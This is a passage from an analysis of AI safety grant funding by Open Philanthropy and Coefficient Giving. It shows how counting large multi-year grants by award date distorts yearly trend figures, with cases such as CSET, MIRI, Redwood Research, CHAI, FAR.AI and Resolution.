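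Coding OpenAI as governance too makes the series even more erratic. OpenAI and CSET alone then contribute $30 million in 2017, nothing in 2018, $55 million in 2019, nothing in 2020 and $46.9 million in 2021, as if the funder had changed its mind about governance every year. Spread over their stated terms, the same grants contribute $10 million, $10 million, $21 million, $11 million and $32 million in those years. The drop in 2020 then comes from the end of the OpenAI grant, and the rise in 2021 from the CSET renewals.

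Open Philanthropy warned readers about this in the same footnote, saying that its yearly governance spending "fluctuates greatly" depending on available staff time and especially on which opportunities it happened to find. Opening a new centre with an experienced director was one such opportunity, and it would not recur at the same size each year.

Even the year of the first CSET grant depends on the source. The database dates it to January 2019. In its review of 2019, Open Philanthropy called it the year's largest recommendation in AI but explained that it had already included the grant in its review of 2018. Using the estimates from the first table, the field's totals for 2017, 2018 and 2019 are $40 million, $10 million and $65 million by the database's dates, and $40 million, $65 million and $10 million by the reviews.
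Counting the grant in 2018 therefore changes that year's fall into a rise of more than half, and the 2019 rise into a steep fall.

The grant also shows how much published estimates for the same year can differ. According to the survey, the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours used the grants database to estimate that donors connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its money, spent about $40 million on AI safety in 2019. The database lists the CSET grant alone at $55 million, so 80,000 Hours can't have counted all of it in 2019. It may have spread the grant over several years or left it out as policy work. Either would be reasonable, but the $40 million isn't comparable with a total for another year that counts grants by award date.

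### Resolution and alignment theory

Resolution started in June 2026 under the name Sequent, with researchers from the alignment team of the UK's AI Security Institute and from Timaeus, a nonprofit that applies a branch of mathematics called singular learning theory to neural networks. Geoffrey Irving, previously the institute's chief scientist, leads it. It aims to find principled reasons to expect that an AI system that behaves well in tests will also behave well where nobody can test it. The work combines theory with experiments and relies heavily on AI to automate both.

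Pirate Wires (2026) dates the announcement of the $160 million grant to the week of July 10. The grant has $108 million in base funding and $52 million that depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power the work needs. The base includes a small budget for Resolution to make its own grants to other researchers and to shared infrastructure. Resolution first spoke with the funder only six weeks before the grant was confirmed.

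According to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), the funder's technical AI safety giving rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, spread across more than 200 grants. Resolution's full grant, including the conditional $52 million, is slightly larger than that entire 2025 total. Without the conditional money, it is 69 percent of the total.

Alignment theory was only one part of the technical work, so the Resolution grant is even larger relative to that topic's funding. Suppose that theory and closely related experiments made up a tenth of the 2025 giving, about $16 million, and that this support continues unchanged in 2026. Coefficient Giving also approved an initial $10 million in 2026 to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute that encourages top mathematicians to work on AI safety. With both new grants, the topic's total by award date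 rises from $16 million to $186 million, almost twelvefold, and Resolution accounts for 86 percent of it. Without Resolution, the total is $26 million, a rise of about 63 percent.

The Tsimerman grant was a separate decision about different people, and it also favours mathematical work on AI safety. Two such decisions in one year make it more believable that the funder has become more interested in theory. They don't show that its interest grew twelvefold, because most of that increase reflects the cost of one organisation's plans. Resolution wants 40 to 80 staff within two years of its launch, pays well above nonprofit norms and expects to spend a lot on computing, which a theory group ten years ago would hardly have needed.

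Public grants for similar work were much smaller. The Alignment Project, run by the UK AISI, which Irving left, had £27 million in total support for alignment research when it announced its first 60 grantees. That is very roughly $35 million, less than a quarter of the Resolution grant. A chart of alignment research funding that combined both funders would show the 60 research groups as a small addition to Resolution.

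If no grant of similar size follows, the theory series will fall sharply in 2027, even though Resolution would be hiring and spending throughout the year. In the example, the series would drop from $186 million to between $16 million and $26 million, depending on whether Tsimerman's institute receives more money. Any correction depends heavily on the term of Resolution's grant, which Coefficient Giving's post does not state. The post does give terms of two years for new support to Redwood Research, which studies how to keep untrusted AI systems under control, and three years for Epoch AI. The full $160 million would be $80 million a year if spread over two years and $40 million a year if spread over four.

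### A smaller share of a much larger field

In May 2026, before Resolution launched, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a post recruiting staff for Coefficient Giving, forecast about $1 billion in AI grants from Good Ventures that year. The March letter had said that AI giving might not increase dramatically in 2026. By September the funder was on track to commit over $1 billion. It committed $352 million in August alone, slightly more than in all of 2025.

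Resolution makes up at most 16 percent of the 2026 total. By the estimates in the first table, OpenAI made up about three quarters of the AI total in 2017 and CSET more than four fifths in 2019. Resolution's grant is more than five times the size of OpenAI's but has far less effect on the field's total. The growth in 2026 doesn't depend on it, since the total without Resolution is still more than $840 million, about 2.4 times the 2025 figure. Taking out the new grants to Redwood Research (more than $70 million) and Epoch AI ($68 million) as well leaves about $700 million, still twice the 2025 figure.

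By the previous section's rule, the noise lies between the largest share and its square root. For the field, that is 16 to 40 percent, or $160 million to $400 million on a total of $1 billion. The increase over 2025 is about $650 million, so chance in the timing and size of individual grants could explain some of it, but probably not most. Coefficient Giving also describes deliberate changes that would raise the total, such as faster approvals and larger budgets for existing grantees.

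Using the example's figures, the same rule gives noise of 86 to 93 percent for alignment theory. Technical safety as a whole is somewhere in between. If the rest of that category only matched its 2025 total, the Resolution grant would be half of the 2026 figure. Its share will be lower if other technical giving has grown, as the Redwood grant suggests.

The larger budget may even make topic series more erratic. Coefficient Giving says that, of the grants over $20 million it has made to reduce global catastrophic risks, most came in 2026, and that it wants to give large amounts from the start to teams it is highly confident in. A $20 million grant stood out in any chart when the field received about $10 million a year outside its largest grants, but in a field with $1 billion it adds only 2 percent to the total, even if it triples its topic's funding.

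## Repeated multi-year support to MIRI, Redwood Research and university centres

Many AI safety organisations receive successive multi-year grants from the same funder. When one such organisation receives most of a topic's funding, the topic's total by award date peaks in the years when the funder renews the grant and falls almost to zero in between.

The height of each peak depends on the length of the grant as well as the yearly amount. A three-year grant of $1 million a year appears on a chart as $3 million followed by two empty years. If the funder then renews for five years at the same yearly amount, the next peak is $5 million, followed by four empty years. The chart shows a 67 percent increase, although the grantee has no more to spend each year than before. The longer gap also makes the funder seem to neglect the topic for longer, when it has actually made a longer commitment.

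### MIRI and mathematical alignment research

MIRI worked mainly on the mathematical foundations of alignment while Open Philanthropy was funding it. Open Philanthropy considered this work very different from other AI safety research, so grants to MIRI would make up most of the funding in any topic narrow enough to describe it.

| Award date | Amount | Term | Amount per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 | – | – |
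| October 2017 | $3,750,000 | 3 years | $1.25 million |
| February 2019 | $2,652,500 | 2 years | $1.33 million |
| February 2020 | $7,703,750 | 2 years | $3.85 million |

The length of the last grant comes from MIRI (2020), because Open Philanthropy's page doesn't state it. When grants are counted in the year they were awarded, general support for MIRI is zero in 2018, peaks in 2020 and is zero from 2021 on. MIRI received $150,000 in 2018 for stipends and guidance to programmers considering a move into AI safety, according to Longterm Wiki's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — AI Safety Retraining Program*, but most people classifying grants would call that field building.

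Open Philanthropy's written reasons give very little support to the interpretation this chart might suggest, that the funder lost interest in the topic in 2018, became enthusiastic in 2020 and then gave up on it.

In 2016, Open Philanthropy had strong reservations about MIRI's research. It was unconvinced that the approach was valuable compared with other directions, and it had trouble judging the technical quality of the results. By October 2017, a highly regarded machine learning researcher had given it a very positive review of MIRI's work on logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them. Open Philanthropy had previously found nobody of that standing who was comparably excited about MIRI's research. The review made it more confident that the research had a "nontrivial chance" of being extremely valuable, but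 its technical advisers' opinions still left it sceptical on balance.

The rise from 2016 to 2017 therefore at least partly reflects a changed judgement about the research. Open Philanthropy's other main reason was unrelated to MIRI's work. It had made more AI grants by then, so it worried less that a large one would look like a special endorsement. The chart also exaggerates the rise. The 2017 award is 7.5 times as large as the 2016 one but covers three years, so if the 2016 grant was meant to last one year, the yearly amount grew only 2.5 times.

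The 2018 figure is zero only because the three-year grant had just started. The 2019 grant supplemented it while it was still running. Open Philanthropy saw much the same pros and cons in 2019 as before, and its committee for effective altruism support set the amount by combining its members' judgements. It gave the same explanation in 2020, when the award was nearly three times as large. By its own account, then, Open Philanthropy's basic assessment of MIRI had hardly changed when the grants peaked.

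Open Philanthropy's yearly support for MIRI grew 3.5 times between 2017 and 2020, but most of that increase matched growth in MIRI's budget. In 2017, Open Philanthropy gave $1.25 million a year and aimed to cover about half of MIRI's budget, which implies a budget of roughly $2.5 million. In 2020, the new grant and the remainder of the 2019 one came to $4.38 million a year. MIRI put this at about 60 percent of its predicted budgets for 2020 and 2021, which implies about $7.3 million a year. MIRI's budget had therefore grown 2.9 times, and Open Philanthropy's share of it 1.2 times. Open Philanthropy could have let its share shrink as MIRI grew, so the increase is still some evidence of confidence in the organisation, but it's much weaker evidence of a new enthusiasm for mathematical alignment research.

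The chart is most misleading at the end of the series. It falls to zero in 2021, although MIRI's two-year grant ran until about early 2022. When the funder didn't renew the grant in 2022, the line stayed at zero. Even a correctly dated fall wouldn't show why the support ended. MIRI may not have asked for more, or may have had enough from other donors.

The size of the 2020 peak also depends on which list the analyst uses. Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2020)* gives $6,243,750, 19 percent less than Open Philanthropy's figure. The other $1.46 million was originally to come from a partnership with Ben Delo, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur. Other funders supplied it after Open Philanthropy dropped the partnership. Adding more funders to the chart would hardly smooth the peak. MIRI's announcement also lists $300,000 from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative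 (BERI), a nonprofit that supports research groups, and $100,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund, but Open Philanthropy's grant was 95 percent of the three combined.

### Redwood Research's gap in 2024

Redwood Research received far more money from the funder than MIRI did. Its main grants before 2026 were:

| Award date | Amount | Term |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $9,420,000 | – |
| August 2022 | $10,700,000 | 18 months |
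| 2023 | $5,300,000 | – |
| November 2025 | $36,566,000 | – |

According to Open Philanthropy, the 2021 row combines four grants, while Good Ventures lists two totalling $8.79 million. The 2025 figure comes from *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026).

The award fell by half from 2022 to 2023, but annual support may not have fallen, because Open Philanthropy doesn't state how long the 2023 grant was meant to last. The 2022 grant provided about $7.1 million a year over 18 months. If the 2023 grant covered nine months, annual support stayed about the same. If it covered a year, annual support fell by about a quarter, and if it covered 18 months, annual support fell by half.

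Redwood's tax returns, collected in ProPublica's *Redwood Research Group Inc*, make it possible to compare the awards with what the organisation spent.

| $ million | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy awards | 9.4 | 10.7 | 5.3 | 0 |
| Redwood's revenue from all sources | 13.9 | 12.0 | 10.0 | 0.02 |
| Redwood's spending | 2.3 | 12.8 | 12.6 | 2.9 |

Redwood's revenue fell by 13 percent from 2021 to 2022 while its spending rose more than fivefold, because it was new and had received money well before it could use it. In 2024, its revenue fell to $22,060. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, an essay on the funding of independent AI safety groups, opens with this drop and suggests it could reflect a deliberate decision by funders, the end of a grant cycle or a change in priorities.

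The timing fits the end of a grant cycle. The 18-month grant ran into early 2024, and Redwood finished 2023 with $8.3 million in net assets, nearly three years of spending at its 2024 level, so it had no urgent need for a new grant that year. Coefficient Giving's November 2025 award was also larger than the three earlier ones combined. That would be surprising if the funder had lost confidence in Redwood, although it could have regained it by then.

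But the grant cycle doesn't explain the whole gap, because Redwood also became much smaller. Its spending fell by 77 percent in 2024, and its 2023 return lists four technical staff who left between June and November 2023. Some of the earlier spending was probably not on research, since the 2022 return includes a salary for the head of operations at Constellation, a shared workspace for AI safety researchers. Still, revenue alone overstates the contraction, because it suggests that Redwood had almost ceased to exist in 2024.

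### How general support drifts between topics

Redwood also changed its research while the funding remained general support. In 2022, Open Philanthropy described it as focused on aligning advanced AI with human interests. The later mission statement in Charity Navigator's *Redwood Research Group Inc* covers the risks of powerful AI systems acting against human interests and techniques for managing those risks. Broadly, Redwood moved from alignment towards control, which means limiting the harm a system can do even if its alignment has failed.

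The grants from 2021 to 2023 have almost identical titles, so the database does not show this change. A coder who goes by Redwood's current reputation would classify all four awards, about $62 million, as control research. The series would then show substantial support for control in 2021, before it became Redwood's main subject. A coder who instead used the descriptions from the time of each award would show $25.4 million for alignment through 2023, nothing for it afterwards, and a jump from zero to $36.6 million for control in 2025.

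The second method is better, but it still treats a grant's topic as fixed on the day of the award. If Redwood changed direction halfway through its 18-month, $10.7 million grant, $5.35 million went to each line of work. General support allows Redwood's staff to move money between topics like this without a new decision by the funder.

Dividing a grant over its term doesn't correct this unless the analyst also assigns each year's portion to a topic separately. Grant lists don't contain the information needed to do that, so it has to come from sources on the organisation's work, such as its publications or annual reports.

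When a funder renews a grant after an organisation changes direction, that is some evidence that the funder approves of the new work. The evidence is weaker if the funder mainly trusts the people and expects them to choose their own projects, because it might have renewed the grant whatever they were studying.

General support can cover several topics, even when an organisation's main subject stays the same. The activities planned under MIRI's 2019 grant included alignment research, a summer fellows programme, internships and workshops for computer scientists. Classifying the whole grant as mathematical research slightly overstates funding for that topic and leaves out some funding for field building.

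### CHAI and the cost of a long commitment

Open Philanthropy funded CHAI, the Berkeley research centre, for much longer terms. Some of the money went to BERI, which spent it on work with the centre.

| Award date | Amount | Term | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2016 | $5,555,550 | 5 years | UC Berkeley |
| November 2019 | $200,000 | 2 years | UC Berkeley |
| November 2019 | $705,000 | 2 years | BERI |
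| January 2021 | $11,955,246 | 5 years | UC Berkeley |
| February 2022 | $1,126,160 | – | BERI |
| After February 2022 | $500,000 | 2 years | BERI |

The 2016 grant launched the Center for Human-Compatible AI under Stuart Russell, co-author of a widely used AI textbook. The grant was probably more than half of Open Philanthropy's AI total that year. Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016)* explains that Russell wouldn't have announced a centre without substantial new funding, and that long-term support would make it easier for him to recruit. Open Philanthropy also thought that new academic centres had contributed to many successful philanthropic efforts to build a field.

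The empty years after 2016 therefore resulted from unusually firm support. The grant gave CHAI $1.1 million a year throughout, against expected spending of $1.5 million to $2 million in its first year. When Open Philanthropy made the grant, it forecast a 50 percent chance that in two years the centre would be spending at least $2 million a year and would have a reasonably good reputation with at least one of its own technical advisers. The funder thus expected to learn a good deal about CHAI by 2018, a year in which the centre's funding is zero when counted by award date.

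Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* dates the renewal to January 2021, seven months before the first five-year grant was due to end. The yearly amount more than doubled, to $2.4 million, and Open Philanthropy intended the extra money to expand research and student training. Because both grants had the same term, the chart's two peaks correctly show the size of this real increase in support, but they are still wrong about when CHAI had the money.

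CHAI's renewal also coincided with two grants to CSET and the first grants to Redwood. These three grantees received a total of $68.3 million in 2021, about as much as the previous section's estimate for all of Open Philanthropy's AI grants that year. That estimate must therefore be too low, and CSET's share of the year's total somewhat smaller than 57 percent. The 2021 peak combines a renewal for an old centre, more money for a recent one and the launch of a new organisation, so it hardly represents a single trend.

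An analyst who groups grants by recipient would miss the BERI money, about 12 percent of the total in the table. Open Philanthropy gave BERI the $1.1 million in 2022 for CHAI's own computing cluster and the later $500,000 for CHAI's interns. Grouping by university would count too much, because Berkeley also received $2.6 million for computing for Jacob Steinhardt's lab, which is clearly a separate project. It received another $775,000 for a lab led by Anca Dragan, one of CHAI's original investigators, and whether that lab belongs with CHAI is debatable.

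### The MIT project and an increase that looks like a cut

Neil Thompson's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) studies trends in AI and computing, including how better algorithms affect economic growth and what deep learning projects cost. Its grant history shows how counting grants by award date can make an increase in funding look like a decrease, or vice versa.

| Award date | Amount | Term |
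|---|---|---|
| November 2020 | $550,688 | – |
| March 2022 | $13,277,348 | 4 years |
| July 2023 | $2,911,324 | 4 years |
| 2025 | $3,600,000 | – |

The project's yearly funding rose by 22 percent when the 2023 grant arrived. The 2022 grant, which paid $3.3 million a year, still had 32 months to run, and the new grant added about $0.7 million a year. The chart shows a 78 percent fall from 2022 to 2023 because it counts each grant in full in the year it was awarded.

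To avoid this mistake, an analyst must know whether a new grant replaces an earlier one or adds to it. The funder's wording sometimes makes this clear. Open Philanthropy called the 2021 CHAI grant a "renewal", and Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2019)* describes a small grant that supplements the original support. But Open Philanthropy writes only that the 2023 MIT grant "follows" the previous one, which could mean either. The safest method is to compare the new award date with the end of the old term, but this works only if the funder has published that term.

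Later additions to a grant can also deepen a gap between years. Good Ventures' *Massachusetts Institute of Technology — AI Trends and Impacts Research* lists the first MIT grant at $275,344, half the amount in the table. Open Philanthropy updated the figure in October 2021 but kept the award date of November 2020. The money added in 2021 therefore counts towards the 2020 total, and the project's series shows nothing in 2021. The funder also revised the 2021 CHAI grant in April 2024, so part of that peak may reflect a decision made three years later.

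A university's name does not reliably indicate a grant's topic. Open Philanthropy's list of MIT grants includes $1.43 million for research on adversarial robustness, or how well models withstand inputs designed to make them fail. That work has little in common with studying the economics of computing.

The large MIT grant and CHAI's renewal both ended in early 2026, counting from the months they were awarded. If the funder replaced both with grants of the same size and length, it would add $25 million to the 2026 total by award date without increasing its yearly support for either recipient.

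### FAR.AI in 2025

The same pattern has begun again at FAR.AI, a nonprofit founded in 2022 that does technical safety research and runs events for the field. Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — AI Safety Research and Field-building* reproduces the funder's description of a three-year grant of $28,675,000, awarded in September 2025. The wiki lists five other grants to FAR.AI since 2023, totalling $4.9 million. On these figures, if each grant is counted in full in the year it was awarded, FAR.AI's funding rises from less than $0.4 million in 2024 to $29.6 million in 2025, although the new grant averages about $9.6 million a year.

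If FAR.AI's funding for the year totalled only a little over $30 million, about 95 percent of it came from this one grant. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) nevertheless presents the funding as a sign of confidence from a diverse group of funders. One of the other supporters is CSET, itself a large Open Philanthropy grantee, so a chart that adds up grants from every funder may count some of the same money twice.

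The grant also covers several topics. FAR.AI plans to grow from 15 to more than 30 researchers, open a technical governance division, train at least 20 fellows a year and hold more workshops. A coder could reasonably classify the grant as technical research, governance or field building, and dividing it properly among them would require seeing FAR.AI's budget.

The Redwood and FAR.AI grants of late 2025 total $65.2 million. If Coefficient Giving counted both as technical AI safety, they make up 42 percent of its $157 million in that category for 2025 and equal 59 percent of the increase over 2024. Coefficient Giving had already funded both organisations, so much of the growth came from larger commitments to existing grantees.

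FAR.AI's grant runs to about September 2028. Unless the funder adds money before then, as it did for MIRI and the MIT project, its grants listed by award date will show no new funding for FAR.AI in 2026 or 2027, when FAR.AI plans to do most of the hiring the grant pays for.

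## Published claims about the trend, retested

The earliest published estimates of AI safety funding largely avoided the distortion from multi-year grants because they were based on spending or on averages over several years. Later analysts charted the grants database directly, and their results depend much more on a few entries.

### Early estimates of the whole field

AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), which also appeared on the Centre for Effective Altruism's blog in February 2017, adds up the AI safety budgets of companies, universities and nonprofits. It estimates totals of $1.75 million for 2014, $3.28 million for 2015 and $6.56 million for 2016, and forecasts $10.5 million for 2017.

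As far as possible, these figures count money in the year the work took place. For example, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, awarded a round of research grants in 2015, and the author assumed that the recipients spent nothing that year, 37 percent in 2016, 31 percent in 2017 and the rest later. The choice matters most for CHAI. Open Philanthropy's launch grant of August 2016 equals 85 percent of the field's estimated spending that year, but that estimate includes only about $50,000 for CHAI.

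The growth from 2014 to 2016 remains large even without MIRI, the largest nonprofit. MIRI's budget in 2016 was $1.75 million, and everyone else together spent $4.8 million that year, 2.7 times the entire field's total in 2014.

The 2017 forecast leaves out the OpenAI grant because Open Philanthropy made it a month after the post appeared. For OpenAI, the forecast includes only the cost of safety researchers, at most 1.5 full-time staff at roughly $300,000 each. A later edition using the same method would also have left out most of the grant's $10 million yearly instalment, since most of OpenAI's work was not on safety. The survey of AI safety funders updated in January 2025 gives the 2017 figure as about $9 million. It may differ from the forecast because of a $1 million guess for the Center for Applied Rationality, which the 2017 post adds only in its charts.

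The $40 million estimate for 2019 includes about a third of the CSET grant. 80,000 Hours' *How are resources in effective altruism allocated across issues?* (2021) averaged Open Philanthropy's grants over 2017 to 2019, on the grounds that they are "lumpy" and often last three years or more, then made minor adjustments and added a rough allowance for other donors.

On the estimated totals given earlier ($40 million, $10 million and $65 million), the three-year average is $38 million, of which the grants to OpenAI and CSET account for $28 million. Three years matches the term of the OpenAI grant but is shorter than CSET's. Spread over their stated terms, the two grants provided $21 million in 2019. The average also depends heavily on the years chosen. It would be about $20 million for 2016 to 2018 and $28 million for 2018 to 2020.

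80,000 Hours concluded that AI was balanced between people and money, but this holds only if the grants to OpenAI and CSET are counted. It valued the work of the 430 most engaged effective altruists in AI at $43 million a year and compared this with $40 million in funding. Without the two grants, funding falls to about $12 million. AI would then have been even shorter of money relative to people than community building and related research, which 80,000 Hours called "a bit people heavy" in the same article. The valuation assumes $100,000 per person, which 80,000 Hours acknowledged was a guess that could be wrong by a factor of ten.

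Comparing the two early estimates also does not show that funding quadrupled between 2017 and 2019, because the first counts spending on safety work, including at companies, while the second averages grants from donors connected with effective altruism. Without the two large grants, the second figure is close to the first.

The 2025 survey of funders is the first of these sources to chart award dates across many years. It reports an average increase of about $13 million a year. If this is the average of the yearly changes, it equals the last year's total minus the first year's, divided by the number of years between them. The OpenAI and CSET peaks then have no effect unless the series ends on one of them. Using the earlier estimates for Open Philanthropy alone, the average yearly increase since 2015 is zero if the series ends in 2018, almost $14 million if it ends in 2019, and zero again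 if it ends in 2020.

The survey also smooths the data with a moving average that weights the current year at 40 percent and the previous average at 60 percent. The 2019 CSET grant then adds $22 million in 2019, $13 million in 2020 and $8 million in 2021. This is much better than a single spike, but it still shows a decline in a grant that was meant to provide $11 million every year.

### A straight line through seven years

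*Open Philanthropy's AI grants*, a July 2022 study, fits a straight line to the yearly totals for 2015 to 2021. The line rises by $9.34 million a year and explains 42 percent of the variation in the totals. The p-value is 0.11, so if there were no trend, a slope at least this steep in either direction would still turn up about one time in nine. The study misreads this as 90 percent confidence that funding rose, but a p-value doesn't give the probability that a trend is real. The p-value also assumes normally distributed errors, which yearly totals with a few enormous grants rarely have.

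It's possible to refit the slope without the original yearly totals. For seven consecutive years centred on 2018, the least-squares slope is

slope = sum of (year − 2018) × total / 28

where 28 is the sum of the squared distances from 2018. Removing a grant therefore lowers the slope by its amount times (year − 2018)/28. The 2019 CSET grant accounts for 55/28, or about $2 million a year. The table ignores inflation, which would change the results only slightly.

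| Change to the data | Slope ($ million a year) |
|---|---|
| As published | 9.3 |
| Without the 2017 OpenAI grant | 10.4 |
| Without the 2019 CSET grant | 7.4 |
| Without the two 2021 CSET grants | 4.3 |
| Without all four | 3.4 |
| All four spread over their stated terms | 8.0 |

The 2019 grant is the largest, but the 2021 grants affect the slope more because they come at the end of the series, where each dollar has three times as much effect. Without the 2019 grant, the p-value rises to roughly 0.2. Grants to two organisations produce more than half of the published slope, although most of the slope remains when those grants are spread over their terms. The rise in Open Philanthropy's support was therefore probably real, but largely a rise in support for CSET.

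The same study found that the average grant shrank by $0.26 million a year, but the p-value was 0.54, and the study sensibly did not extrapolate from it. A regression on the logarithm of grant size would have better tested whether typical grants were shrinking, because the sizes fit a lognormal distribution (p = 0.3) far better than a normal one (p = 3 × 10⁻²⁰). A $55 million grant would have had far less influence on that regression.

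The forecast for 2025 was $105 million, while users of the forecasting site Metaculus predicted $70.4 million at the time. Both were much too low. Coefficient Giving's total for technical safety, security and field building in 2025 was $351 million. The study's category was different, since it included policy but left out field building under other labels. But technical safety alone came to $157 million, so the forecast was too low despite the difference in scope.

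The published standard error implies a 90 percent prediction interval for 2025 that runs from under $10 million to about $200 million. Removing the four large grants would have made the forecast worse by cutting it to about $39 million. Checking for large grants can show how much a past trend depends on them, but it can't predict whether a funder will expand.

### The 83 percent fall in technical safety funding

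*Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* found that funding outside evaluations fell from $62.1 million in 2022 to $43.4 million in 2023 and a projected $10.8 million in 2024. The analysis appeared in October 2024, when the downloaded data included $28 million in technical grants for the year so far, 68 percent of it for evaluations. Multiplying the remainder, about $9 million, by 12/10 to extend ten months to a full year gives the published projection.

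Three entries make up 62 percent of the published 2022 figure of $62.1 million: $14.5 million for a group of alignment projects, $13.3 million for the MIT research on AI trends and $10.7 million in general support for Redwood Research. All three must be included in that figure. The AI-labelled entries for 2022 total $72.3 million, of which $4.8 million went to the Center for a New American Security for AI governance, which is clearly policy work. Leaving out that grant and any one of the three would bring the total below $58 million.

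The MIT grant is a questionable fit for technical safety. The analysis's forecasting category would suit research on AI trends, but the headline total includes that category.

The next table removes the three entries or spreads them over time. It divides the MIT grant by month over its four-year term and the Redwood grant by month over its 18-month term. Open Philanthropy gives no common term for the group of alignment projects, so the last row assumes two years.

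| Treatment ($ million) | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | Change, 2022 to 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 62.1 | 43.4 | 10.8 | −83% |
| Without MIT | 48.8 | 43.4 | 10.8 | −78% |
| Without MIT and Redwood | 38.1 | 43.4 | 10.8 | −72% |
| Without all three entries | 23.7 | 43.4 | 10.8 | −54% |
| MIT and Redwood spread | 43.9 | 53.9 | 14.7 | −66% |
| All three spread | 34.8 | 61.1 | 16.5 | −53% |

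No single entry accounts for the 2024 fall, and funding still drops by more than half when all three are removed. The fall from 2022 to 2023, however, disappears if the MIT and Redwood grants are removed from the 2022 figure or spread over their terms.

These rows do not adjust the years equally, however, because they count 2023's large grants in full. Three of those grants, to Epoch AI, Redwood and the Center for AI Safety, total $16.2 million. If they were the three largest that year and the analysis counted all of them as technical, the remaining funding rose slightly, from $23.7 million in 2022 to $27.2 million in 2023. Spreading every 2023 grant would also move some of that year's money into 2024.

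The 2023 figure is also hard to reconcile with the survey of funders, which puts all of Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants that year at $46 million. That total would leave only $2.6 million for policy and evaluations together. The two analysts must have filtered or coded the grants differently, so combining their figures in one series could produce a trend that reflects only this difference.

Revisions to old grants add a smaller uncertainty. A later Good Ventures list shows $16.6 million for the group of alignment projects, $2.1 million more than the original amount. If the October 2024 download already had the larger figure, the fall without the three entries would be 50 percent instead of 54.

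### Money missing from the 2024 total

The 2024 figure was also too low. FAR.AI's page *Grantmaking* describes a $12 million grant from Open Philanthropy that pays for its programme of grants to academics and independent researchers. The grant, dated June 2024, is too large to be part of the $9 million that the analysis found for work other than evaluations. It wouldn't fit among the evaluations either, because they totalled about $19 million and most of those grants were related to one call for proposals on benchmarks (standard tests of AI systems). The grant must have been missing from the download, outside the AI filter or among the policy grants.

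Late posting is the most likely explanation. In a reply to the analysis, an Open Philanthropy grantmaker pointed out that the funder had approved some 2024 grants but not yet posted them on its website. The projection scaled up the posted total to account for the last two months of the year, but this doesn't correct for grants missing from the first ten months.

Adding the $12 million grant raises the 2024 projection to $22.8 million and reduces the fall since 2022 from 83 to 63 percent. The grant's topic is harder to determine, because FAR.AI chooses the research projects later from expert nominations. One project uses games such as chess and Go to study how to explain the decisions of superhuman AI. A coder working from Open Philanthropy's database could not have known about such projects.

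A change in labels also hid some later grants. In 2022, Open Philanthropy put about $5 million for MATS, a programme that trains alignment researchers, under its AI heading. Open Philanthropy's *AI Safety Support — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0* lists two further grants in May 2024, totalling $2.4 million, under "Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building". FAR.AI's general support also had the AI label in 2022, but Good Ventures' *FAR.AI — General Support (2024)* puts $2.2 million over three years under the capacity building label. An analyst who filtered for AI would have counted the earlier grants and missed the later ones, and so reported a fall even if support had stayed the same.

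Adding these grants and the $12 million raises the 2024 figure to $27.3 million and reduces the fall to 56 percent, with the 2022 figure unchanged. Open Philanthropy also awarded FAR.AI $2.4 million in 2024 for several alignment research projects. If the download included that grant, the grant made up more than a quarter of the $9 million.

Longterm Wiki's list also understates FAR.AI's funding in 2024. It shows less than $0.4 million, but the three FAR.AI grants described here total about $16.6 million. The $28.7 million award in 2025 was therefore a much smaller increase than the list suggests, although most of the 2024 money was for FAR.AI to pass on to others.

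Open Philanthropy later reported in its review of 2024 that it had committed roughly $50 million to technical safety research that year, about $25 million of it for benchmarks. Coefficient Giving's later figure for technical safety in 2024 is $46 million. Non-benchmark funding was therefore about $21 million to $25 million, which is at least twice the projection but 60 to 66 percent below the published 2022 total.

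The review also warns that the database gives "an increasingly inaccurate picture" of the organisation's work, because it generally leaves out grants the organisation advises for donors other than Good Ventures. Those donors supplied about 15 percent of the money the organisation raised or directed in 2024 across all causes, but the share for AI safety may have been quite different.

Spreading the three large 2022 entries over their terms reduces the fall from the published 83 percent to between 12 and 23 percent. Funding in 2022 comes to $34.8 million. In 2024, the parts of those entries still being spent add $5.7 million to the funder's figures, for a total of $27 million to $31 million. This estimate is rough because it counts other 2022 and 2024 awards in full, leaves out money from 2023 grants that continued into 2024, and assumes a two-year term for the alignment projects. But it is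 probably closer than the published figure to the change in what researchers had to spend.

Counting evaluations as technical funding also makes the fall smaller, even when grants are dated by award. The 2022 database can include at most about $3 million in evaluation grants, so total technical funding that year was between $62 million and $65 million. It fell to between $46 million and $50 million in 2024, a drop of 19 to 29 percent. Much of the published decline is therefore due to a shift towards evaluations within the technical programme.

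### One large grant or one call for proposals

A funder that opens a call for proposals on one subject can award dozens of grants within a few months, which affects a yearly total much as one large grant does. A leave-one-out test, which removes one grant at a time, won't detect this. Removing any one benchmark grant from the 2024 data would probably make little difference, but removing the whole call would take out most of the evaluation funding.

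General support for Redwood and the benchmark call provide different evidence about the funder's views, though. The general support depends on a judgement about one organisation, which can change its research later. For the benchmark call, Open Philanthropy chose the subject itself and then found many applicants worth funding. The resulting peak is good evidence that it wanted more work on benchmarks in 2024, but weak evidence of a lasting preference, because it may not repeat the call.

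The largest entry in the 2022 data also came from a call for proposals. Open Philanthropy names 24 recipients for the $14.5 million, an average of about $0.6 million each. Seven worked on techniques for enhancing human feedback, seven on truthful and honest AI, and two on measuring and forecasting risks. Removing this entry as a single outlier discards 24 funding decisions across several research topics. The table row that removes only the MIT and Redwood grants is therefore the fairer test of whether the trend depends on individual large grants. It shows a 72 percent fall before any correction to 2024.

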